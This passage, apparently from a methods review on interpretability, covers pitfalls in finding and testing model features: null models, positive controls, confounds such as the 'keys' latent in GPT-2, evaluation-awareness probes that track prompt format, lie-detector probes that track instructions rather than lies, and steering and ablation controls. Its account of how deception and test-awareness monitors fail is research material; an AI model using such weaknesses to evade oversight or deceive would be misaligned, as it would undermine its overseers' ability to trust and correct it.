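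Reblitz-Richardson's main fix is to rescale every coordinate to the same variance before computing the directions and the null. An alternative is to remove each coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance. As expected, rescaling did not change the result for OLMo-3, which has no dominant coordinate. But the two fixes can give conflicting results. In one test, the refusal direction scored 0.20 after rescaling, above the controls at 0.10. With the dominant coordinates removed, it scored 0.21, well below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or token position in such cases, because no adjustment to the null will settle the question. Rescaling can also remove real differences in variance along with the unwanted ones.

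### When the positive control fails

OLMo-3 had a different problem at the decision token, just before the model's answer. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and measured how much of it lay within the moral subspace. These directions should have passed, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's threshold of 0.557. Because directions that came from moral contrasts failed the test, a low score for the refusal direction, such as 0.3, would not have shown that refusal is unrelated to moral content.

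This time, no single coordinate caused the high threshold. The largest held only 0.2% of the variance, and rescaling lowered the threshold only to 0.52. The activations effectively varied in about 15 dimensions (their participation ratio was 14.7), so a typical random direction has √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length in any three of them. The moral directions therefore scored about the same as typical random ones.

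One fix is to measure at the tokens of the request, where activations vary in more dimensions and the positive control passed. Another is to compare two directions at the decision token by their cosine. Reblitz-Richardson did this for the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgment and found no cosine above 0.10. This is not enough to support Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the two are actively separated, because the null's threshold was 0.41, which implies that roughly a third of random pairs would have a cosine below 0.10.

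A low participation ratio does not by itself make a position unusable. In GPT-OSS-20B, activations at the decision token also varied in few dimensions, but the moral directions scored 0.53, above the threshold of 0.48. Researchers need to run the positive control to find out whether a position is usable. The evidence for all these failures comes from one research programme and four models, and each failure was established in only one or two of those models. The paper also covers only the failures that the programme caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many the programme missed.

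A positive control can show that a study is too small. In one part of *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature*, the smallest detectable effect was 0.081, about three times the 0.025 that fine-tuning, the positive control, had produced. Its effect there could not be distinguished from the differences between training runs. A null result in that part is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

Researchers can also build the positive control themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each active with its own probability, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. A search for a rare feature in such an SAE would probably fail even though the activations contain it.

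The deception team could run a similar test on its own data by splitting 40 honest prompts into two random groups, picking a latent that fires on most of them, raising its value in one group by 1.4 standard deviations and running the whole search. Repeating this with many latents would show how often the search finds a difference of that size. With 20 prompts per group and a Bonferroni correction over 32,768 latents, it would find the planted difference only about 15% of the time. The planted difference should be about as large as the one the team expects from deception. A contrast between English and French prompts would be a poor positive control, because a search could easily detect it and still miss subtler differences.

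## Confounds: a real difference with the wrong name

A team can correct for every test it ran, count its prompts properly, find a larger difference than its null models produce, and still give a latent the wrong name. The deception latent, for example, may respond to role-play instead if only the deceptive prompts involve it. A difference due to noise tends to disappear when the team writes new prompts, but one due to a confound like this comes back whenever the team writes them in the same way. Such a replication shows that the difference is real, but it doesn't test whether the latent's name is right.

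Accuracy on held-out data has the same limitation. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this with an image model in *Probing the Probes*. For each of 148 objects, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then took 50 images without the object that this probe had misclassified as containing it, and trained a "false positive" probe to tell them from other images without the object. On new images, half of which contained the object, the false positive probes detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. Most of an ordinary probe's accuracy could therefore come from things that tend to accompany the object, such as grass or fences for a horse. The comparison may overstate this, because the false positive probe is trained on images that score highly on the ordinary probe, and so learns the same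 direction, including any part that represents the object itself.

### Imbalances that arise by chance

Confounds can also arise by chance, especially in small samples. Suppose there are 20 traits that a model might represent, such as whether a prompt is long, is phrased as a question or contains the word "please". Each trait occurs in half of all prompts, independently of the others. With 10 prompts per condition, there is a 4.1% chance that a given trait's frequency differs between conditions by at least 50 percentage points, for example because it occurs in eight deceptive prompts and three honest ones. The chance that at least one of the 20 traits differs that much is 1 − (1 − 0.041)²⁰, or about 57%.

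| Prompts per condition | At least one trait differs by 30 points | At least one trait differs by 50 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.8% | 57% |
| 20 | 81% | 4% |
| 50 | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | practically zero |

A latent that detects a trait present in eight of ten deceptive prompts and three of ten honest ones has a Cohen's d of about 1.1. Real prompts have far more than 20 traits, though many are related and rare ones seldom produce such large gaps.

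A chance imbalance is sampling noise, and a permutation test that shuffles whole prompts accounts for it. Its effect is easy to mistake for a stable finding, though, because it persists in any repetition that reuses the prompts. The team could find the same latent after sampling new responses, or similar latents in five other models, and every result would still depend on one unlucky set of prompts. Independently written prompts would expose the problem. But if the team asks a language model to write 200 more prompts using the first 20 as examples, the new prompts may copy the imbalance and make it a permanent confound.

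### Reasoning latents and the word "wait"

Researchers looking for reasoning inside language models often compare activations on text where a model solves a problem step by step with those on ordinary text. But the reasoning text also contains many more phrases such as "wait" and "let us". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents found this way respond to the reasoning or to the phrases.

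The study used six open models and took 1,000 texts from each of three collections, two of reasoning text and one of general web text, cutting each text to 64 tokens. It recorded each latent's highest activation in each text, computed Cohen's d between reasoning and web text, and kept the 100 latents with the highest d. The average d of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the main configurations of model, layer and dataset. With 1,000 texts per collection, chance would give the best of 16,384 latents a d of only about 0.2, so noise can't explain the candidates.

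Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect latents for cue words. They write an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. An SAE with penalty λ on latent activity shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue occupies a single coordinate of size a, while the rest is divided among many coordinates with a typical size of b/√(k − 1). If a and b are both 1, λ/2 is 0.3 and the variation covers 100 directions, the SAE keeps the cue at 0.7 but retains less than 0.1% of the squared length of the rest.

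The calculation assumes that only the cue has a stable direction, and this assumption is close to the conclusion. If reasoning had its own stable direction, the SAE would preserve it as easily as the cue. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning that a model represents in a spread-out way, but not whether models represent reasoning that way. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their experiments.

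In the first experiment, they found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or inserting them with the words that usually precede them. Each candidate's result was its largest increase in activation under any method. Across 22 configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small increase (d of 0.2 or more). In the 14 main configurations, an average of 44% showed a large increase (0.8 or more), 12% a medium one and 18% a small one. The small increases are the weakest evidence, because taking the largest result from several methods makes a small increase more likely to appear by chance.

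The remaining candidate latents responded little to inserted tokens, so Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini proposed what each latent might detect and wrote text that fitted the description but contained no reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay". It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the latent most. A text without reasoning counted as a success if it produced more than half of the latent's highest activation on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5%. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early after three successes of each kind. Based on all the evidence, Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning features and classified 236 as confounded with high confidence.

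### Are the criteria too strict?

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning latent to activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, to stay inactive when other text merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and to remain stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the logic. These are reasonable requirements for a latent named "reasoning". The thresholds are not especially strict either, since a paraphrase counted against a latent only if it almost eliminated the activation.

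The search may be too strict a test. Three successes of each kind in ten rounds show that counterexamples exist but don't measure how common they are, and a thorough search might find them for almost any latent. Running the same search on latents with an undisputed meaning, such as one for French text, would provide a positive control. If most of those also failed, the result of zero out of 248 would provide little evidence about reasoning.

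The tests also use text that the model reads rather than writes. Following someone else's argument may involve different latents from working out an answer, so a latent used in the model's own reasoning could fail these tests. A latent that handles one step, such as checking a calculation, would also not activate on reasoning in general.

A latent can depend on particular words and still matter for reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that "therefore" and "so" tend to accompany correct reasoning, while "wait" and "alternatively" often accompany incorrect reasoning. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests the words carry some information about how the reasoning is going. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied what happens just before a model writes "wait". They estimated how much each of 32,768 latents raised or lowered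 the probability of that word, then amplified the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. On one example problem, amplifying some of these latents made the model return to an earlier step, express uncertainty or finish its answer, while amplifying others only made it repeat "wait".

They then tested four of the latents on 100 maths problems. Amplifying them made the typical response 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original 81% for three of the latents and fell to 61% for the fourth. These latents influence how the model writes out its reasoning, but there is no sign that they improve it. Ma and colleagues' explanation would be that a latent raises the probability of "wait", and the model then continues as texts usually do after that word. Blocking the word while amplifying the latent would help to test this. If the model still went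 back to check its work, the latent would be doing more than making "wait" likelier.

Even latents tied to a single word can have real effects. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off such latents and found that this significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of SAE and layer. This supports calling them word latents rather than reasoning latents.

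Ma and colleagues' steering test adds little. They amplified three candidates in one model and describe the effect on benchmarks as minimal or slightly harmful, but one candidate reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Amplification that strong could damage a model in many ways. The counterexamples are better evidence, but they support only the conclusion that ranking latents by how strongly they separate reasoning from web text mostly finds latents for the style of reasoning text. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, latents that combine words with some aspect of reasoning may still exist, and a model may spread its reasoning over many latents.

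### The keys

A confound can also come from a single word in a carefully controlled task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, studied why GPT-2 small, an early language model, sometimes fails to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". They generated 300 such prompts from templates with different names, places and objects, and the model got 61 of them wrong. They compared 24,576 latents between failures and successes.

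After a strict correction for multiple testing, 146 latents differed significantly. The strongest had a d of 2.93 and was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Its label on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, was about encryption and security keys, which seemed puzzling until Moghadasi and Ghaderi sorted the prompts by object. The latent was almost inactive except on the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these (93.3%) but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

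Their first explanation was that the phrase activates a representation of cryptographic keys, which then interferes with the task. They tested it in three ways:

1. They removed the latent's contribution from the activations on the 45 prompts. Accuracy should have risen, but it went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is a change from three correct answers to two.
2. They trained a classifier to predict failure from the raw activations, without an SAE. Its AUC was 0.929, about the same as the 0.927 for a classifier that used the top 100 latents. The single latent reached 0.839.
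3. They generated new prompts with different random seeds. In all five sets, including the original, the model failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys, but this latent ranked first in only one.

The ablation is evidence against the simple explanation, but it is not decisive. The next nine latents had d values from 2.66 to 2.90 and probably respond to the same phrase, so removing one could leave most of the information in place. A change in ranking is also unsurprising when the d values are this close. The raw-activation baseline shows that the SAE did not improve prediction, but it does not show whether the model uses the latent.

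Sorting by object was the most informative check. Without the prompts about keys, only five latents remained significant and the largest d fell to about 1.4, although the comparison also had less power with only 19 failures left. The original sample was smaller than it looked. A claim about which objects cause failure rests on eight objects, and most of the failures came from one of them, so any latent that responds to "keys" would have looked like a predictor of failure. The keys prompts may have failed for a reason unrelated to cryptography, since "The keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the house", and the scoring would have counted that continuation as a failure.

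### Evaluation probes that detect a format

In safety research, probes for evaluation awareness (whether a model can tell that it is being tested) have a similar problem, because tests and ordinary requests also differ in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the source and format of prompts independently. The test questions came from standard benchmarks, and the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Devbunova matched the two groups in length and had a language model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The casual "test" prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing whether models can follow a dialogue.

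One probe learned from benchmark questions and ordinary requests only, as in earlier studies. Another learned from all four groups. This is how often each classified new prompts as tests, using activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary requests | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
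| Casual lines from a test dataset | 0% | 100% |

The probe trained in the usual way tracked the format almost perfectly. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect on its output, so the probe was responding to format rather than tone.

These were less clearly mistakes. An ordinary request rewritten as a question with four options looks like a test, and nothing in the model's input shows where the text came from. Format is legitimate evidence of being tested, so a model that really was aware of tests might respond the same way.

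Devbunova concludes that training on all four groups lets a probe learn the context, but the probe probably learned to recognise the datasets instead. The last row of the table shows that it classified every opening line from MuTual's everyday dialogues as a test, although these lines contain little to suggest one. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have relied on recognising the source. The MuTual lines were also shorter than the other prompts. A fair test would use benchmarks and conversations from other sources.

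Weak baselines can hide this kind of confound. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported an AUC of 0.816 for its probe, against 0.517 for random probes, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. It concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than spurious correlations. Noël later trained a simple classifier on word counts from the same test set and got an AUC of 0.993. Words like "choice" and "would" indicated tests, and words like "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. The two results are not directly comparable, because this classifier learned from the test set's labels and the probe did not. But the classifier's result shows that a high score on this test set doesn't require a representation of being tested.

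### Lie detectors that detect obedience

Prompts for training lie detectors often tell the model to lie, which makes it hard to tell whether a detector is picking up the lying or the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies and deception on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The false answers came from the characters, and the true answers came from the same models acting as a normal assistant. Most of the probes had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe could also have identified the false answers from the instruction at the start of the prompt.

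They then placed both answers after the same character instruction. One probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328, both worse than guessing. A probe trained on a much larger dataset barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. In its training data, true and false answers followed identical instructions.

That probe failed a different test. The prompt told the model to put the answer to a simple sum in square brackets, and the probe scored a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. Its AUC was 0.032, so it almost always rated the wrong answer as more truthful. All the other probes also scored below chance, except one that had given inverted results on the original answers. Models usually follow instructions and tell the truth, so ordinary training data does little to separate the two.

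Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the model was instructed to give false answers. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character instruction and 1.0 on the test with brackets. The perfect score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove that confound, but the characters were new to the probe. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, one older probe scored almost perfectly on the test with brackets and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

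Whether these failures concern lying depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs scores poorly under this definition, but it could still detect when the character says something it believes is false.

Unprompted lies provide a more natural test. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the lies came from models instructed to deceive. Of the lies told without such instructions, the detector caught only 9% for the smaller model and 2% for the larger. The detector may be responding to the instruction rather than the lie, but according to the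 paper, the unprompted lies were also subtler, which could also explain the low detection rates.

### How to test a name

An easy first check is to train a classifier on only the words of the prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that classifiers using word counts usually identified malicious requests with more than 95% accuracy, close to the near-perfect accuracy of probes on model activations. When a word classifier does this well, a probe's high accuracy on the same prompts can't show that it detects anything deeper than words. The probe or latent doesn't necessarily rely on words, though, because harmful requests naturally contain words related to the harm, as when a request for a bomb mentions bombs.

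Matched pairs control for topic and length, but not for the words that differ within each pair. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording that suggested a test or ordinary use. If every test prompt contains the word "benchmark", the direction may represent that word. The deception team could vary how it introduces the reason to lie and check that the latent activates on every version.

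Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes still classified 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. After the language model paraphrased these versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had apparently learned how the requests were phrased, although paraphrasing may also have made the text more like the harmless training examples. An equivalent test of the deception latent would use the same role-play without the lie.

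Inserting a suspected cue tests whether the cue alone can trigger a probe or latent. Wang and colleagues used harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and their probes misclassified 40% to 80% of them. The deception team could add "you are playing a character" to its honest prompts. If the latent activates, role-play alone can trigger it. The team should also try inserting an unrelated sentence of the same length, because any addition might change the activation.

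New datasets can reveal confounds the researchers haven't thought of, provided other people collected the data differently. Wang and colleagues' probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out requests from the datasets used for training, but recognised only 0% to 43% of the malicious requests in two other datasets. Some of that drop could come from a threshold that no longer fits, so researchers should also report the AUC. Success on a new dataset is convincing only if the suspected confound is absent there or correlates with the label in the opposite direction.

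If the team can't collect new data, it may try to remove a confound by regression, which estimates the difference between conditions while holding the confound constant. This is impossible if every deceptive prompt involves role-play and no honest prompt does. If 18 of 20 deceptive prompts and 2 of 20 honest ones involve it, the adjusted estimate is only about as precise as one from seven prompts per condition with role-play balanced between conditions. Regression also removes only what the team measures. Suppose role-play explains the latent's entire d of 1.4, but 30% of the variance in the team's role-play ratings within each condition is error. A linear adjustment would then leave about 30% of the difference, or a d of at least 0.4. With 200 prompts per condition, this remainder would have a p-value below 0.0001 and look like a real deception effect. A curved relationship, for example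 between activation and prompt length, can leave a similar remainder.

Writing half of the prompts in each condition as role-play avoids these problems, because role-play then can't explain the difference between the averages. This works only for traits that can vary separately from deception. All deception involves presenting as true something the speaker believes is false, so no set of prompts can hold that constant while varying deception, and removing it by regression would remove deception too.

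## What interventions add and what they leave open

Suppose the deception team has ruled out role-play and every other confound it can think of, so its latent really does respond to deception. The latent may still play no part in producing the lies. To find out, the team has to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

It could do this by steering along the latent's direction or by ablation, which removes the feature, usually by setting the latent to zero or to its average value. The results bear on three separate claims:

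1. Difference: the activation differs between deceptive and honest prompts.
2. Effect: changing the activation changes the output.
3. Use: the model relies on this part of the activation when it deceives without any intervention.

A difference in activations doesn't guarantee that steering along it will change a model's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether a Gemma model distinguishes realised gains and losses from those that exist only on paper. A linear direction captured this distinction even on kinds of prompts not used to build it, but steering along the direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between the size of the activation difference and how well steering worked, perhaps partly because noise inflates that size.

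Even if intervening on a feature changes a model's output, the model doesn't necessarily use that feature in normal operation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that steering can bypass the computation that would normally have produced the feature.

### Why observed activations don't determine an effect

Guo and colleagues prove that a comparison of activations can leave even the sign of an intervention's effect open. Let F(x) be the model's output for an activation x, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and let x₁ … xₙ be the activations on n prompts. These differ from one another in at most n − 1 directions, just as three points always lie in a plane. If activations have more dimensions than that, there is a direction v perpendicular to all the differences. Now imagine a second model with the output

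G(x) = F(x) + t × (v·(x − x₁))

where t is any number. On each of the n prompts, v·(x − x₁) is zero, so the two models give identical outputs. Every correlation, p-value and probe that a researcher could compute from these prompts would also be identical. But a push of size ε along v changes the second model's output by an extra tε, which can be positive or negative and as large as one likes.

The 40 prompts in the deception study differ in at most 39 of 4,096 directions. A steering push in a direction unrelated to the prompts would have more than 99% of its length outside those 39, and the argument applies if any part of the push lies outside them. Guo and colleagues compared groups of at most 11 prompts, and a typical steering push lay almost entirely outside the directions in which those prompts differed.

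The proof doesn't cover steering along the difference of means itself, because that direction is a combination of the observed differences. Even there, a probe's slope can have the wrong sign if the output curves. Suppose two prompts have activations of −1 and 1 along some direction, and the output is 2x − x³. The output rises from −1 to 1 between the prompts, so a probe fitted to them would have a positive slope. But the slope of the output at each point is −1, so a small increase in the activation would lower the output.

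### Using gradients instead

These results limit what a researcher can learn by watching the model, but anyone with access to its weights can compute the missing information. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slope of the output with respect to every number in the activation. Guo and colleagues multiply these slopes by the planned change and average over prompts:

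predicted effect = average of (change in activation · gradient of output)

They tested this on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included capitals, antonyms and arithmetic, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They measured effects on held-out prompts, comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and length. For comparison, they also predicted each effect with a linear probe that related a latent's direction to the output across prompts.

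When Guo and colleagues ablated single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect, depending on the model. The probe was correct in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing, mostly because it read only the last token. It predicted no change for a latent that was inactive there, and they counted this as a wrong sign. Both methods predicted more than a negligible effect for 331 latent-task pairs, and their predicted signs differed in 114 of these, or about a third.

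In the "Turkish" example, ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the correct answer's probability, although it changed the activations four times as much as ablating the latent ranked 23rd. Ablating the lower-ranked latent slightly raised that probability. The gradient closely predicted both effects. The lower-ranked latent's effects on similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy were much smaller, and neither ablation changed the model's top answer on any of the three prompts.

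For small steering pushes, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect for all 380 latent-task pairs tested. This is close to a check on the arithmetic, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small push. With pushes as large as each latent's highest observed activation, the predicted sign was still right in at least 93% of cases. At five times that size, the prediction was off by more than half for most latents.

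The gradient can mispredict the effect of ablation for the same reason. In one of Guo and colleagues' toy examples, the activation x is 0 or 2, the output is x²/4, and ablation sets x to zero. The gradient predicts an average change of −1, but the actual average change is −0.5, as the probe predicts.

Gradients were also useful for choosing latents. Guo and colleagues used each selection method to build sets of up to ten latents, then ablated them on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their advantage over the method that had produced the "Turkish" ranking was not statistically clear. Finding latents with a large effect on one answer's log-probability is also a limited goal. To use gradients, the deception team would first have to reduce lying to a differentiable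 quantity, such as the difference in log-probability between a true and a false answer.

### When a random direction does more

An effect of steering is specific to a direction only if perturbations of the same size in other directions don't produce it. Reblitz-Richardson steered models along a direction for harmfulness, and 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B flipped between complying and refusing. This looked like evidence that the direction influences whether a model complies.

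A later control on Llama used 100 items and 20 random directions, and pushed activations by half their length and by their full length. The harmfulness direction flipped no replies at either strength. Most replies started near the boundary between the two outcomes, and the random directions flipped many of these. Across the 20 directions, the 95th percentile of the share flipped was 61% at half strength and 83% at full strength. The original 23% did not replicate, but Reblitz-Richardson did not retest Qwen.

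Adding a random vector to an activation can change behaviour because it weakens everything else in the activation. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding one of equal length leaves the original content at about 71% of its strength after rescaling. Adding one half as long leaves it at 89%. The gap between the model's scores for the two replies then shrinks, and if the scores were already close, the added noise can change which reply scores higher.

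The harmfulness direction did have a consistent effect. It moved every item further toward the safe side, from an average margin of −1.8 to about −3.9 at half strength and −4.4 at full strength. Replies already on that side can't flip when pushed further from the boundary, so the flip count didn't reflect this shift. Reporting the margin as well would have shown it.

Steering passed such controls in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026). On held-out prompts, steering along differences of means increased the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while three kinds of control direction had effects near zero. The first kind had the same length as the steering directions, and the second came from the same prompts with shuffled labels. The third disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering directions did, so it is the strictest test of whether steering works merely by disturbing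 the model. Because there were only 20 control directions of each kind, the paper treats comparisons with their extreme values as descriptive. It also notes that a direction with a specific effect may not be the model's only representation of the behaviour.

A direction can also outperform random directions without being specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested function vectors, which are directions meant to make a model do a particular task. In Llama, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, the target vector scored 0.544 and a random direction scored 0.175, but three non-random comparison directions scored 0.612 to 0.665. With only the random control, the Qwen result would have looked specific to the task. The deception team should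 therefore compare its direction with those for other properties, such as role-play or a formal tone, as well as with random ones.

### When the output has no room to move

Reblitz-Richardson studied refusal by copying activations between matched requests, a technique called patching. The patches clearly affected refusal in OLMo-3, but in Llama 3.1 8B the changes had no consistent sign (median +0.029, standard deviation 0.31). The intervention itself seemed to work, because the same patch consistently shifted the model's moral judgments.

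Reblitz-Richardson attributes the erratic results to a ceiling, since Llama already refused most or all of the harmful requests. A push that would raise a refusal rate from 50% to 73% would raise a 98% rate only to 99.3%. Incidental differences between the requests then dominate, and ratios between effects become meaningless. If patching the whole activation changes refusal by 0.002 and patching part of it changes refusal by 0.01, the part appears to account for 500% of the effect. A ceiling explains the lack of an average effect better than it explains the large scatter, although the scatter did grow somewhat with the severity of the requests, as would be expected with a ceiling.

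If a model already shows a behavior on nearly every prompt, testing more prompts of the same kind will not help show whether an intervention increases that behavior. Researchers can instead use prompts on which the model shows the behavior about half the time, or test whether intervening in the opposite direction reduces it.

An intervention can also miss a real effect if it is made at too late a layer. Removing harmful content from Llama's activations had a consistent effect on refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, by which point earlier layers had apparently determined whether the model would refuse. A team that intervened only at layer 16 might have concluded that the content does not affect refusal.

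### Patching through an unintended pathway

A researcher can take an activation from another prompt and copy only its component along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can create an effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, although it seems safer than steering because the copied value is one the model really produces.

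Their smallest example is a network with input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a connection but is always zero, and the third carries the signal. Now run the network on x and patch in the component along h₁ + h₂ from a run on another input, x′. The hidden units become

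h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The network behaves exactly as if its input had been x′, so the patch looks like a perfect success. But it worked by using variation in a unit that doesn't affect the output to activate one that is otherwise silent.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must name the person who receives something. They trained a direction in the MLP component of one layer to reverse the model's preference between the two names. Patching this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP component strengthened it by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. This should make no difference if the rest of the direction carries the signal by itself, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction trained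 on the activations between layers passed the same test. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after, where a reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The toy example is open to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden units turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal, so whether a direction is illusory depends on which directions one treats as the units. Makelov and colleagues have a stronger case in GPT-2, where earlier work had found no significant role for that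 MLP layer and patching the whole layer failed.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of an activation can change the output more than patching all of it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, patching along h₁ − h₂ moves the output back by the same amount.

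Training a direction to maximise its effect favours parts of the activation that other parts would counteract if they were patched in too. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5 0.5B, one trained direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from maximising the effect to matching the effect of replacing the input. Directions trained for a large effect also changed the answer at places in the network where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

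A direction whose effect exceeds that of patching the whole activation may be an illusion, but the excess doesn't prove it. The direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' test also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). A difference of means involves no training on the output, so the method does not itself favor large effects, but a team introduces that bias if it tries many layers and strengths and keeps whichever changes the output most. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes related interventions that appear to reveal causal features but work through spurious pathways, and it warns against claims that rest on high intervention accuracy alone.

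### When ablating a real feature changes nothing

Ablation might seem to settle the question of use, since a model that relies on a feature should behave differently without it. But suppose that a model lies if either of two features, a or b, is present:

output = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Consider a model that computes a + b − ab from two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1. When both features are 1, the output is 1. Ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. A team that tested one feature at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Gradients would also miss both features, because the slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when b is 1, and the same is true with a and b swapped.

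*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and regards it as the main reason causal methods can support several incompatible explanations. Redundancy may also be why ablating the top latent in the "keys" study didn't help the model.

Models can also compensate for an ablated component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for single attention heads across ordinary training text, but described it as imperfect and noisy. In such cases, ablation would understate a component's importance, though it would not always hide it completely.

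In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single SAE latent rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. The paper instead used steering in both directions, which adds a signal that redundancy can't mask. Steering is a reasonable way to find effects, but it makes it harder to show that the model uses a direction, since steering along that direction can change behaviour even if the model never relies on it. Ablating related latents together would address redundancy more directly.

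The size of an ablation matters too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that setting a component to zero and setting it to its average can have very different strengths, and that either may fall outside the range the model normally produces. Zero is a normal value for an SAE latent, which is inactive on most tokens, but it can be far from the usual values along a difference-of-means direction. If activations along that direction average 30 on honest prompts and 34 on deceptive ones, setting them to zero shifts them by more than seven times the difference between the conditions, and any resulting change in behaviour could be due to damage to the model.

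### Which claim each test supports

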